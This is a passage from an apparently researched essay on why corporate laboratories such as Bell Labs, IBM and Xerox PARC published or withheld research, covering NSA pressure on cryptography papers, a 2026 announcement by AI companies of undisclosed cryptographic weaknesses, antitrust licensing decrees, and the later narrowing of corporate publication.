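In 1989 Ralph Merkle, a cryptographer at Xerox PARC, wrote a paper describing two new ciphers and a function for detecting changes in files. He had designed them to run quickly in ordinary software, whereas the Data Encryption Standard worked best on special chips. Xerox distributed the paper for several months without conditions, then told Merkle that he couldn't submit it to a journal.

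The explanation comes from John Gilmore, a programmer who wanted strong encryption to be available to everyone. In a message to an internet discussion group, *Merkle's "A Software Encryption Function" now published and available* (Gilmore, 1989), he reported that Merkle had telephoned him that day. According to Gilmore, a division of Xerox sold a lot of equipment to the NSA, and the agency had threatened to buy elsewhere if the paper appeared. No law allowed the NSA to stop publication, so Xerox's choice was a "business decision".

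Gilmore had a copy and did no business with the NSA. He offered to mail the paper to anyone who sent him $10, and about twenty minutes after his first message he posted the text to the discussion group. He stressed that Merkle hadn't asked him to do it. Xerox's attempt to withdraw the paper failed because it was already circulating and one reader with no ties to the company was willing to release it. Merkle published a version of the work at a cryptography conference the following year.

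Gilmore's account is second-hand and takes Merkle's side. Neither Xerox nor the NSA gave its version in the exchange, and Xerox may have acted on a hint, or out of caution, without any explicit threat. But his account is specific about the commercial tie and fits Ritchie's experience. In both cases the agency had no legal power over the paper and could only try to persuade. A company with a large government contract has more reason to comply than three researchers working on a hobby.

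Merkle's paper also shows how the secrecy about DES did harm. He wrote that he had no particular reason to suspect a trap door in IBM's tables, but that it would be better if the criteria for choosing them were public. Soon after Biham and Shamir rediscovered differential cryptanalysis, the attack that IBM's designers had guarded against, they used it to break a version of Merkle's file-checking function. If IBM had published its rules in 1977, Merkle would have known what to defend against. Because Gilmore and then Merkle made the function's design public, other people could find the weakness before many systems depended on it.

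### The announcement of December 2026

In a joint statement posted on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They have also restricted internal access to the findings.

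The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself, so users can't fix them by correcting one program and have to switch to different cryptography. The post-quantum standards, which cryptographers developed to resist future quantum computers, are a suitable replacement. Anthropic and OpenAI said that the weaknesses don't affect these standards and aren't an immediate threat to the public. Both companies plan to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

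The US government had known for months. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the Trump administration and the leading AI companies began private talks in the summer. The companies reportedly told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests AI models, that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the relevant mathematics, and the administration asked them to pause this work. VandeHei couldn't establish whether all of them did, but a day later Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, reported, citing Reuters, that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had.

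The public first heard from the government on 2 December, when the NSA urged the operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography and said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting systems in use. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects the early reactions, including a message from Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare. He confirmed that Cloudflare had received a briefing and said he couldn't yet give all the details, so at least one other large company knew more than the public did.

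Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the discovery the next day. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that it was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He wouldn't name the algorithms, but said that there was no immediate threat and that he didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery. When asked who had made it, he referred the question to the NSA. His confirmation means that the claim doesn't rest on the companies' word alone, although the British agency had learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels, and other cryptographers still have nothing they can check.

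Anthropic did publish some of its findings about cryptography. On 30 November it released four papers on the mathematics behind the post-quantum standards. One described a new way a quantum computer could attack the standards, and the other three gave results that support their security. Martin (2026) reports in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that the attack would need many times more operations than there are atoms in the universe. The NSA's visitor had made a similar distinction in 1978, when he objected to a method that worked on machines in service but not to papers about obsolete ones. In both cases the decision depended on whether anyone could use the result against a working system.

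### Who was told, and who decided

The table compares the four cases that involve cryptography.

| Work | First outsiders to see it | Who decided to withhold it | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM's attack on ciphers | The NSA | IBM, after talks with the NSA | 1990, through independent discovery |
| M-209 paper | *Cryptologia* and the NSA | The three authors | 2015 |
| Merkle's ciphers | Readers of a Xerox draft | Xerox | 1989, within months |
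| Weaknesses found by AI companies | The US government | Anthropic and OpenAI, in consultation with the government | Existence in December 2026; methods still secret |

In the first and last cases, the government learned of the result before almost anyone else, and the secret held at least for a time. By the time the NSA heard of Merkle's paper, it had already reached ordinary readers and Xerox could no longer contain it. The M-209 paper falls between these cases. Reeds and Morris had each sent earlier work on the machine to a collector of such material, and later learned it had circulated privately. But the full method stayed out of print because all three authors chose to withhold it.

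The NSA's interest in secrecy seems to have changed between the 1970s and 2026. In the 1970s it benefited if foreign governments kept using weak ciphers, so it wanted indefinite silence. In 2026 it told Americans to stop relying on the affected cryptography, and silence about the method gives them time to do so. Similarly, security researchers commonly report a flaw privately to whoever can repair it, wait, and then publish. But they usually set a date, and Anthropic and OpenAI haven't said whether or when they will publish their methods. The NSA still reads foreign communications, so it may want the details kept secret for longer than American users need.

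The government may soon be able to do more than persuade researchers to withhold their work. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) cites two people familiar with the matter who said that the NSA was considering sweeping restrictions on AI-powered cryptography research at AI companies. Constantin reports that these could include requiring security clearances for the researchers and giving the agency a first look at their findings. Under such rules, a researcher in Ritchie's position would no longer be free to decide whether to publish.

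### How soon could others find the same weaknesses?

A company that withholds a discovery keeps its advantage only until somebody else makes the same discovery. University groups were working on processors like the 801 about five years after IBM started, and researchers outside AT&T had competitive versions of Karmarkar's approach after about two years. Differential cryptanalysis took sixteen years to rediscover, but few people outside governments were working on ciphers in the 1970s.

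The weaknesses of 2026 are likely to stay secret for a much shorter time. Anthropic and OpenAI found them separately within what they call "recent months", though the exact interval between the two discoveries isn't public. The companies use similar methods and recruit from the same small group of researchers, so their discoveries are weaker evidence that outsiders will find the same weaknesses than the case of Biham and Shamir, who had no connection with IBM. Still, other organisations are also building strong models, and the two companies pointed out that not all of them are American. They cited Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, for the view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

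The announcement may help others find the weaknesses. A mathematician who knows that a weakness exists, and that an AI model found it, has good reason to devote time and computing power to the search. Trade-press reports of the 801 encouraged Patterson and Ditzel in much the same way, though the reports lacked the details. But without a warning, hardly anyone would have hurried to replace the cryptography, and the companies and the government chose to announce the discovery while keeping the method secret. Theft could also end that secrecy early, and VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials fear China could steal the work.

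The value of the delay depends on how quickly users change their systems. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish changing theirs within months. Britain has kept its timetable, under which organisations should move their highest-priority systems by the end of 2030, though Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of the country's internet traffic. If somebody rediscovers the attack in 2028, many organisations could still be exposed. Changing systems also doesn't protect old messages, and the NSA warned that adversaries are already storing encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. This is an argument for keeping the method secret even after most users have moved.

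A drawback of partial disclosure is that outsiders can't judge a claim without seeing the evidence, as AT&T's critics had found in the Karmarkar case. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how even security experts struggled in the first days of December to tell how serious the threat was. Cryptocurrency prices plunged, cybersecurity shares soared, and a US official felt the need to assure people that nobody was draining their bank accounts.

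### The secrets that held

These cases are a poor sample of what laboratories withhold, because all of them have at least partly come to light. Hickman's work became known because AT&T kept his notebook and a historian read it. IBM's team could speak once Biham and Shamir had repeated its discovery, which left no reason for silence. Ritchie wanted to tell his story, and Merkle had a friend who was willing to annoy Xerox. Companies have also lost many of their research records, so there is probably no remaining evidence of some secrets.

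The lengths of time are biased as well. Historians can measure how long a secret lasted only after it has ended, so an average of known cases leaves out secrets that are still kept and makes secrecy look less durable than it is. The subjects are probably unrepresentative too. Half of the six historical cases concern cryptography, a field whose researchers study secrecy and like to write about it. Most of what Bell Labs and IBM kept back was probably duller, such as furnace temperatures or the order of steps in a factory, and nobody has had a reason to write about it.

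Outsiders also find it hard to tell at the time whether a company is hiding anything. According to *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Zvi, 2026), the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in late 2026 that AI companies were almost certainly withholding major results. Zvi thinks that misreadings of this remark started many of the rumours that followed. On 28 November the mathematical consultant John Cook gave a reason to doubt the rumours in *Cryptography in the Age of AI* (Cook, 2026). Four days later the NSA announced that the companies had made such discoveries and had already reported them.

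## Did openness depend on monopoly and antitrust?

AT&T's monopoly helped it keep magnetic recording off the market, but it may also explain why Bell Labs could publish so much. Telephone customers had no alternative, so AT&T lost little when outsiders read its research. IBM dominated computing and Xerox dominated copying, and the American government brought antitrust cases against all three. A company in that position also gets less from a patent, because a court may order it to share the invention and penalise it for holding so many patents.

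A protected market would let a company afford openness, while fear of the government would give it a reason to be open. If a protected market was enough, the laboratories should have been open before the government sued, and other monopolies should have been open too. If fear was the cause, openness should have increased when the antitrust cases began and decreased after they ended.

Bhaskarabhatla and Pennings argue that fear of antitrust action was the main cause of openness. In their account, a dominant company before 1930 could cite its research as a defence against such action. This changed in 1938, when Thurman Arnold, who saw corporate laboratories' patents as an abuse of power, took over the Justice Department's antitrust division. The number of antitrust cases in the United States rose from 57 in 1935–39 to 223 in the next five years. The government settled cases through consent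 decrees that imposed compulsory licensing, which required companies to let anyone who applied use their patents, sometimes for free.

### The three decrees

The government sued AT&T and its manufacturing subsidiary, Western Electric, on 14 January 1949, seeking to separate the two companies and make AT&T license its patents. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) reports that the complaint accused AT&T of refusing licences to competitors and threatening them with infringement suits.

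AT&T described its policy very differently. In the same year, its vice president Keith McHugh used the company magazine to announce the open licensing policy that Ralph Bown later quoted to his staff. AT&T charged royalties of 1% to 6% of the licensee's net sales price, or less if the licensee offered patents in exchange. McHugh was writing as the case began, so he may have been answering the complaint. Even so, AT&T promised open licensing seven years before a court ordered it.

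Judge Greene (1983), in *United States v. American Telephone & Telegraph Co*, recounted how the company settled its earlier antitrust case. AT&T's executives asked the Defense Department, which relied on Bell Labs for military research, to intervene. The defense secretary sent the attorney general a letter, drafted by AT&T, opposing the separation of Western Electric. In 1953 the attorney general told AT&T's general counsel that the company could find practices to give up with "no real injury" to its business. AT&T submitted its list of proposed concessions in June 1954, and Watzinger and colleagues report that the only major one was compulsory licensing.

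AT&T therefore offered its patents to keep its factories, which suggests that its managers didn't think the company's dominance depended on the patents. Investors don't seem to have worried either. By early 1954, as a settlement became likely, AT&T's shares had gained about 11% relative to other companies in the Dow Jones index, and they kept that gain when the decree came.

Courts approved AT&T's decree on 24 January 1956 and IBM's a day later. Xerox settled an antitrust case with the Federal Trade Commission in 1975.

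| Decree | Patents covered | Royalties |
|---|---|---|
| AT&T, 1956 | All patents, in every field | None on patents issued before the decree; reasonable royalties on later ones |
| IBM, 1956 | Patents on punched cards, card machines and computers that IBM held by the start of 1961 | None on existing patents for cards and card-making machines; reasonable royalties on the rest |
| Xerox, 1975 | Copier patents in the United States and abroad, including those issued until 1981 | None on each company's first three licences; then at most 1.5% of the licensee's revenue |

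AT&T's decree also barred the company from any business except telecommunications. The decree excluded General Electric, Westinghouse and the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) from the free licences because they already exchanged patents with AT&T.

In *United States v. International Business Machines Corporation* (1956), the federal district court in New York defined the "future" patents covered by IBM's decree as those that IBM came to own or control within five years. Bhaskarabhatla and Pennings describe the decree more broadly, as covering all of IBM's existing and future patents. A company that wanted to use the patents had to agree to license its own computer patents to IBM for a reasonable royalty, which gave IBM some of the freedom of action it wanted. For five years IBM also had to supply working drawings and production methods for its older punched-card machines, but not for its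 computers.

The five-year limit is a problem for the antitrust explanation. IBM could refuse licences on anything it invented after 1960, yet it made most of its defensive disclosures after that date. If antitrust caused those disclosures, it must have done so through fear of another case or through habits IBM had already formed.

None of the three decrees required a company to publish research. They reduced the value of patents, which can lead a company to keep more inventions secret.

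### A model of patenting under threat

Bhaskarabhatla and Pennings set out their argument as a small mathematical model. A monopolist patents a share P of its inventions and discloses the rest defensively. A patented invention is worth M if the government leaves the company alone. A disclosed invention is worth a smaller amount, D, because rivals can use it too. If the government acts, a patented invention is worth only D − C, because the company loses its exclusive rights and pays a penalty C. The probability of government action is zP, which rises with the share of inventions the company patents, and z measures how readily the authorities react.

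One sentence in the paper attaches the two patent outcomes to the wrong probabilities, but the formula has them the right way round. The average value of an invention is

P[(1 − zP)M + zP(D − C)] + (1 − P)D

which simplifies to

D + P(M − D) − zP²(M − D + C)

The middle term is the gain from exclusive rights, and it grows in proportion to P. The last term is the expected loss from government action, and it grows with the square of P because each additional patent increases the risk to all the others. The company does best when it patents the share

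P* = (M − D) / (2z(M − D + C))

Suppose that M is 10, D is 6 and C is 4. If z is 1, the best share is 4/16, so the company patents 25% of its inventions and discloses the other 75%. If z is 0.5, it patents 50%. The probability of government action, zP, is 25% in both cases, because when authorities are stricter, the company reduces its patenting until the risk returns to the same level. Even if the penalty is zero and z is 1, the company should patent only half its inventions, because it still wants to avoid losing its exclusive rights.

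Bhaskarabhatla and Pennings's model leaves out secrecy and scientific papers, so it can explain only the choice between a patent and a defensive disclosure. They predict that IBM would disclose good inventions as readily as weak ones, but this follows directly from their assumption that every invention has the same value.

The model also predicts that a company will spend less on research as antitrust risk increases. IBM's research and development spending rose from 10% of net income in 1948 to 50% in 1960, even though it fought an antitrust case and accepted a decree during that period. The computer market was growing quickly, so this doesn't refute the model, but antitrust risk evidently wasn't the main influence on IBM's research budget.

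### Testing the model on IBM

The government sued IBM again in early 1969, accusing it of monopolising data processing and proposing to break it up. Four competitors also sued that year. Bhaskarabhatla and Pennings compared the years of the government's case, 1969 to 1982, with 1958 to 1968. After allowing for research spending as a percentage of sales, they found that the share of inventions that IBM disclosed was about 19 percentage points higher during the case. When they followed individual inventors over time, using almost 38,000 observations, they found an increase of about 10 points.

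The company-level result rests on 25 yearly figures, 11 before the suit and 14 after. The disclosed share had already tripled between 1958 and 1967, and the regressions don't control for a trend. Even if the share had stayed at its 1967 level, its 1969–82 average would have been well above the average for the earlier years. The inventor-level regressions have the same weakness. They use far more observations, but all the inventors worked for the same company and faced the same lawsuit, so the data still cover a single event.

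The timing is better evidence. Bhaskarabhatla and Pennings used a statistical test to look for a break in the trend of IBM's disclosures, and found one in 1970 for disclosures as a whole and for semiconductors and disk drives separately. Something at IBM probably changed around then, and a suit that threatened to break up the company is a plausible cause. But new instructions to the invention committees, given for some other reason, would produce the same pattern. Thomas Watson Jr., who had run IBM since the 1950s, also left early after the suits began. Without a similar company that wasn't sued, the figures can't show what caused the change.

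The antitrust explanation fits the end of the case less well, because IBM's disclosures continued to rise until 1990 although the American suit ended in 1982. Bhaskarabhatla and Pennings point out that the European Commission had opened its own case in 1980. IBM settled it in 1984 by agreeing to give rivals, for five years, the information they needed to make compatible products. They add that IBM's points system went on rewarding inventors for disclosures. If that helps explain the rise, a disclosure programme can continue long after the threat that started it has gone.

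### Xerox's disclosures

Xerox's record also supports the argument. The company began a defensive disclosure programme in 1976, the year after its antitrust decree. That year it had 460 patents and 456 defensive disclosures. In 2000 it had 1,028 patents and 21 disclosures, or 2% of the total. These figures are for the whole company, and Bhaskarabhatla and Pennings don't say how many of the inventions came from PARC.

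Xerox printed the inventors' names and the relevant patent class with each disclosure. Bhaskarabhatla and Pennings take the patent classes as a sign that Xerox would have patented these inventions if it had not feared antitrust action. The start of the programme fits their explanation well. The end again fits less well, because the licensing order didn't cover patents issued after 1981, but Xerox cut its disclosures sharply only from the mid-1990s. Its patenting had been rising since 1986, when it had new leadership and Texas Instruments won an infringement case against Japanese companies, which showed that patents could be worth enforcing.

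### What other companies did with the patents

The AT&T and Xerox decrees also show how much a dominant company loses when it gives up exclusive rights. AT&T's decree made 7,820 patents, or 1.3% of all unexpired American patents, free to use. About 58% of the AT&T patents were used mainly outside telecommunications, partly because Bell Labs had done military research during the Second World War.

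Watzinger and colleagues measured later invention by counting how often other companies' patents cited AT&T's. They compared each AT&T patent with other companies' patents from the same year and technical field that had been cited equally often before 1949. Citations to the two groups followed the same trend until 1954. From 1955 to 1960, AT&T's patents received 17% more citations than they otherwise would have. The increase began a year before the decree, but AT&T had proposed compulsory licensing in 1954, so companies could have expected it. General Electric, Westinghouse and RCA, which gained nothing from the decree, did not cite AT&T's patents any more than before. This makes it less likely that citations rose because the patents had become more useful to everyone.

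New companies and individual inventors accounted for much of the change. Their citations rose by 32%, compared with about 6% for large, established companies. In telecommunications, however, Watzinger and colleagues found no increase. AT&T's local telephone companies still bought their equipment from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else, so a rival could now use AT&T's inventions for free but had almost nobody to sell its telephones to.

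An earlier draft, *Antitrust, Patents, and Cumulative Innovation*, put the increase in citations at 7%, so the size of the effect depends on how one measures it. The published article, *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020), again found an increase only outside telecommunications.

Xerox's experience was different. According to *Antitrust and (Foreign) Innovation* (Mamrak, 2023), Xerox had about 95% of the American market for plain-paper copiers and more than 2,000 patents. It refused to license them to competing makers of these copiers and sued IBM and Litton Industries when they released their own machines. The FTC concluded that the patents were the main barrier to competition. After the 1975 decree, other companies filed about 160 more patent applications a year in the affected fields than they otherwise would have, an increase of about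 1.4%. Nearly all of the increase came from established Japanese companies. Canon, Ricoh and others entered the American market with small, cheap desktop copiers, and Xerox soon lost its dominant position.

Charles River Associates' *How compulsory licensing shaped innovation in the Xerox case* (2026) attributes the difference between AT&T's and Xerox's licensing policies to the source of each company's market power. AT&T controlled the telephone network and the companies that bought equipment for it, so it could share its patents and still keep out competitors. Xerox relied on the patents themselves to keep competitors out. A monopoly therefore makes it easier for a company to share knowledge only if the monopoly doesn't depend on that knowledge. The different sources of market power would explain why AT&T was advertising licences in 1949, while Xerox turned down every rival copier maker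 in the 1960s.

The comparison is limited because patents are already public. The decrees gave other companies the right to use inventions they could already read about, so they show what AT&T and Xerox lost by giving up exclusive rights. A company could lose more by publishing a result that no outsider knew about, especially if it had no patent on it.

### Open before the decrees

Bell Labs was publishing important work long before 1956. Clinton Davisson and Lester Germer published their evidence that electrons behave like waves in 1927, two years after the laboratory opened. Claude Shannon's theory of information and the first papers on the transistor appeared in 1948, so the government's 1949 suit can't have caused their publication. However, AT&T did have earlier reasons to be careful. It had settled an antitrust dispute in 1913, and a federal investigation in the 1930s found that it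 controlled 9,255 patents but used fewer than half of them.

The suit may have had more influence on licensing. Watzinger and colleagues quote Gordon Moore, a founder of Intel, who credited it with allowing an independent semiconductor industry to get started. Mervin Kelly of Bell Labs had the case in mind when he supported sharing the transistor in 1952. But the decree itself seems to have had little additional effect on semiconductors. In *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger (2022) found that use of the transistor in later inventions rose sharply after AT&T began licensing the patents and holding symposia in 1952, but that a later cut in royalties brought no further increase.

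This history is evidence against the claim that antitrust made Bell Labs open, but it is consistent with the claim that monopoly did, because AT&T had its monopoly throughout. Two cases are evidence against monopoly as a general explanation. Xerox had a stronger hold on copiers than IBM had on computers, yet it shared nothing until the FTC forced it to. AT&T itself concealed Clarence Hickman's work on magnetic recording to protect its monopoly.

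Companies with serious rivals also published. General Electric and Westinghouse competed in electrical equipment, and both had technical journals by 1904. Philips, a Dutch company outside most American antitrust policy, published one from 1936 to 1989. A company journal is weak evidence of how much a laboratory released, and all three were large companies with strong patents. But these cases make it hard to argue that only monopolists could publish.

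Regulation may have protected Bell Labs as much as monopoly did. Regulators let AT&T earn a set return on its investment, and Watzinger and colleagues think this is the most likely reason the company cut back so little on invention after losing its exclusive rights, although Bell Labs did concentrate more on telecommunications, the only business the decree left to AT&T. IBM and Xerox had no regulator to guarantee them a return, so they had to recover the cost of research from customers who could, at least eventually, buy from someone else.

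### Defensive disclosure and open science

AT&T faced the same kind of threat as IBM but kept patenting at close to the rate of comparable companies. It secured its freedom to use inventions by patenting and licensing them, while its scientists published in journals. Bhaskarabhatla and Pennings suggest that their conclusions about IBM also apply to AT&T, but their model predicts a shift from patents to defensive disclosures, and AT&T was open without making that shift.

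A company can also disclose many inventions defensively without being open about its science. The IBM and Xerox figures count only patentable inventions, so the disclosed share could rise while a company's scientists published fewer papers.

A disclosure programme did not guarantee openness at Xerox. The programme was still new when the company told PARC's staff not to let outsiders see inside the Dover laser printer.

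## Why did publication narrow when the parents came under pressure?

The American government dropped its case against IBM in 1982, and AT&T gave up its local telephone companies on 1 January 1984. Over the next two decades all three parents lost much of the market power that had helped pay for research. AT&T split itself up, IBM lost about $16 billion between 1991 and 1993, and Xerox came close to bankruptcy in 2000.

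A laboratory can publish less for three reasons, though people often describe what happened to these laboratories as a single decline. The company may employ fewer scientists who do publishable work. It may keep the scientists but move them to product work, which produces fewer papers. Or it may let the research continue but tighten the rules on what they can release. Counting papers would show the same drop in each case. The difference matters to outsiders because tighter rules leave finished results hidden inside the company, whereas in the first two cases the discoveries are never made.

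### Bell Labs: new work for the same scientists

Before the breakup, AT&T could spread the cost of Bell Labs across most of the country's telephone bills. Afterwards it had to compete to sell long-distance calls and equipment. The local companies, now independent, could buy switches from anyone, and they set up their own research organisation, Bellcore, with staff from Bell Labs. A paper on telephone switching could now help a rival win an order from AT&T's largest customers.

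Bell Labs continued to publish basic science for years. In 1986 its physicists reported that a single focused laser beam could hold a microscopic particle in place, and one of them, Arthur Ashkin, later shared a Nobel Prize for this line of work. The larger change came in the first half of the 1990s. MIT Technology Review's *Bell Labs Is Dead, Long Live Bell Labs* describes how the laboratory scaled back fundamental science in favour of applied projects and business objectives.

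*Research Scope Narrows*, a 1995 press report, says that Bell Labs had changed what it spent its research budget on without cutting it. George Brown, a former chairman of the House science committee, complained that AT&T had reorganised the laboratory to develop products for its operating divisions, and that the laboratory now did only a fraction of its old long-term research. William Brinkman, then a vice president at Bell Labs, defended the change, saying, "There is no divine right to support a field of science forever."

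AT&T could redirect its scientists without much visible effect on spending, because they were a small part of Bell Labs. Noll put the Research Area at about 6% of the staff. If that proportion still held, moving half of the researchers to product work would have changed the duties of only about 3% of the laboratory's employees.

In 1996 AT&T kept some of the researchers and put the rest, along with the Bell Labs name, into its equipment business, Lucent. The split further weakened the case for basic research. *The decline of science in corporate R&D* (Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, 2018) repeats the economist Richard Nelson's 1959 point that, because nobody can predict where basic research will lead, a company with many lines of business is more likely to have a use for the result. AT&T had run an entire telephone system before 1984, while Lucent only made equipment and by 2002 had shed its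 office-telephone and microchip divisions.

Just before 2000, MIT Technology Review thought that Bell Labs had recovered and was "hungrier, faster on its feet" than it had been for decades. The share price of its parent company, Lucent, peaked at about the same time. Telephone companies that had borrowed heavily to build networks then stopped ordering equipment, and Lucent lost about $28 billion in two years. It merged with the French company Alcatel in 2006. In 2008 Alcatel-Lucent withdrew from basic physics to focus on fields closer to its products, such as networking and wireless communication. By then only a handful of people at Bell Labs still worked on basic physics. The laboratory published less in this last phase because it had fewer scientists.

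There is little sign that Bell Labs also tightened its rules. Natelson remembered a light check of his drafts in the late 1990s, and in 2003 Brinkman still said that the laboratory published its research openly. The new procedures of 2002 were a response to Jan Hendrik Schön's fraud, meant to catch false results rather than to keep research secret. His fabricated papers inflated Bell Labs' output in 2000 and 2001, so paper counts for those years are misleading.

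### Odlyzko's explanation from inside Bell Labs

In *The decline of unfettered research* (1995), Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at Bell Labs, tried to explain the change while it was happening. He used "unfettered" for research that scientists choose themselves, without having to show that it will help their employer. He gave an example from General Electric in 1956, when Henry Ehrenreich, a new physicist, asked his supervisor for a topic and was told the choice was his. Ehrenreich asked how he would be judged at the end of the year, and the supervisor said he would call the people at Bell Labs and ask how Ehrenreich was doing. A scientist in that position had a strong reason to publish, because his employer relied on outsiders to assess his work.

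Odlyzko thought this kind of freedom had almost disappeared from industry by 1995, although total research and development spending was still rising. He didn't blame short-sighted managers. If unfettered research had been the best policy for a company, he argued, the companies that kept it should have pulled ahead by then. He didn't blame impatient investors either, since they had just valued Netscape, the maker of a web browser, at $2 billion before it had made any profit.

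He blamed the success of research. The volume of technical publications had grown more than tenfold since the Second World War, so a company that made a discovery soon had competitors working on it too. Xerox commercialised xerography, the process behind its copiers, in 1950, and for several years it could patent related techniques while hardly anyone else took an interest. When two IBM researchers in Zurich announced a new class of superconductors in 1987, other laboratories made important further discoveries within weeks. Even if the materials had become a large business, IBM would have had to share the profits with the owners of patents on those later discoveries.

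Steady progress also made a single invention less valuable. Microprocessors were doubling in power every 18 months, or gaining about 26% every six months. An invention that made a chip 25% faster therefore put the company only six months ahead, and gave it no lead if adding the improvement delayed the product by six months.

Finally, Odlyzko argued that companies in the 1990s had less reason to wait for research to pay off because they could earn high returns by building products from existing knowledge. He compared them to a farmer who won't improve the land because a bank offers a guaranteed 50% a year. At that rate, $1 billion received in 15 years is worth only about $2.3 million today, compared with about $240 million at 10% a year. Some discoveries still took 15 to 30 years to reach the market, so managers found the research behind them hard to justify during a computing boom.

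This argument explains why a company would want fewer scientists choosing their own problems. It doesn't involve tighter rules on papers, and Odlyzko circulated his frank essay under his Bell Labs address. He supported the kind of research he described, and the same month he wrote a shorter piece for research managers titled *We still need unfettered research* (Odlyzko, 1995). After the 1996 split he worked at AT&T's new laboratory. *The future of research*, which he wrote there, reported that researchers whose funding had survived still had to promise immediate practical results.

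His explanation accounts for the direction of the change better than for its timing. Science had been growing for centuries and its growth affected every company, but AT&T and IBM changed course within a few years of each other, after both began to face stronger competition. He was also writing about his own employer, which may have made him less inclined to blame its managers.

### IBM: fewer papers and far more patents

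IBM changed its policy before its worst losses. *An Organizational Perspective on Patenting and Open Innovation* (Bhaskarabhatla and Hegde, 2014) dates the change to 1989. American law had made patents more valuable in the early 1980s, but IBM's practices still discouraged them for most of the decade. Then its finances weakened, a new head of research and development took over, and the company began to promote patenting.

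According to Bhaskarabhatla and Pennings, IBM's central research laboratory had become unsustainable because the company earned so little from its inventions. IBM set up a team called the Patent Factory to patent a larger share of its inventions, and started to reward inventors whose patents later brought in licence fees. Arora and colleagues add that IBM's scientists could previously earn most of their points from defensive disclosures, but now had to earn between 25% and 50% of them from patents.

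Bhaskarabhatla and Hegde give yearly figures for the whole company. The table shows five of those years, with spending in constant 2000 dollars. The last column shows patent applications divided by spending.

| Year | Research and development | Successful patent applications | Applications per $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | $3.2 billion | 532 | 165 |
| 1984 | $5.2 billion | 487 | 93 |
| 1989 | $7.2 billion | 709 | 98 |
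| 1994 | $3.9 billion | 1,844 | 470 |
| 1998 | $4.7 billion | 3,777 | 798 |

From 1989 to 1998, IBM cut its spending by about a third, while its successful patent applications rose more than fivefold. A comparison group of 114 electronics and semiconductor companies raised its spending by 23% over the same years and roughly doubled its patents. Since IBM's scientists can't have become eight times as inventive per dollar, most of the increase must have come from patenting inventions that IBM would previously have disclosed or ignored, or from dividing its inventions into smaller patents.

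The policy brought in money. Bhaskarabhatla and Pennings report that IBM's licensing revenue rose from $30 million in 1992 to $390 million in 1993, $646 million in 1995 and $1.5 billion in 2000. They collected these figures from press reports, and the thirteenfold rise in one year may partly reflect different ways of counting. But the later figures fit IBM's own statement, in MIT Technology Review's *Big Ivory Takes License* (2003), that patents had earned it roughly $10 billion over the previous decade. The revenue for 2000 was less than 2% of IBM's sales, but it equaled about a third of the company's 1998 spending on research and development, so a research director defending a budget could hardly ignore it.

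The new policy restricted the use of IBM's inventions more than knowledge of them. Other companies could still read about an invention, but they now needed a licence to use it. IBM sold licences to almost anyone willing to pay. Bhaskarabhatla and Hegde conclude that the policy improved IBM's finances but made its research less beneficial to the rest of the industry.

IBM's scientific papers followed a different course, rising from 594 in 1981 to a peak of 1,212 in 1992 and then falling to 602 in 2006, according to Arora and colleagues. The number kept rising for three years after the patent drive began, and it had also risen while the number of people with doctorates at IBM fell from about 1,600 in 1986 to 1,000 in 1990. Papers often appear a year or more after the work, which would explain some of the delay. The doctorate figures include some auxiliary staff, so they are only a rough guide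 to the number of active scientists.

IBM began publishing fewer papers during its deepest cuts, when its spending on research and development dropped by 37% from 1992 to 1994. Fewer scientists would eventually mean fewer papers, but by 1998 spending was higher than in 1994, and the number of papers kept falling until 2006. The shift toward commercial work probably explains much of the later decline. Arora and colleagues note that IBM required its research units to become more commercial, and scientists who needed patents to advance had less time to write papers.

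There is less evidence that tighter rules narrowed publication in these years. IBM's 1989 reforms changed what the company rewarded, but scientists could still publish a result after IBM had applied for a patent. The clearest new restriction on papers at IBM came a decade earlier, when the company decided it might sell its database research.

### PARC: strict rules in good times

Xerox imposed its strictest known limits on PARC's papers in the early 1970s, when it still dominated the copier market, and relaxed them as its position got worse. By the time PARC described Smalltalk fully in print, between 1981 and 1983, Japanese companies had taken much of Xerox's market and many of PARC's leading researchers had left. A parent under pressure can thus become more willing to release work, at least work it has no plans to sell.

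When IBM restricted its database papers and Xerox kept the Dover printer secret, each company was protecting work that was close to a product, and neither decision depended on a shortage of money. Financial trouble seems to have affected PARC mainly through its staff and its choice of projects.

In 2002 Xerox turned PARC into a subsidiary that had to find outside customers for its research. Contract work can limit publication even if the parent's rules don't change, because a customer who pays for a result usually wants a say in who sees it. In 2023 Xerox gave PARC to SRI International, a non-profit research institute, and so gave up control over what PARC's researchers could publish.

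It is uncertain how far PARC's output of papers fell in these years. Arora and colleagues give yearly totals for IBM, but not for PARC or Bell Labs. There is much stronger evidence that companies in general published less.

### Papers from 4,608 companies

Arora and colleagues linked scientific articles to publicly traded American companies between 1980 and 2006. The 4,608 companies in their sample all spent money on research and development and held at least one patent. Their employees wrote or co-wrote 452,297 articles. Over the period, the average number of articles per publishing company fell by about 60%, while the average number of patents roughly doubled.

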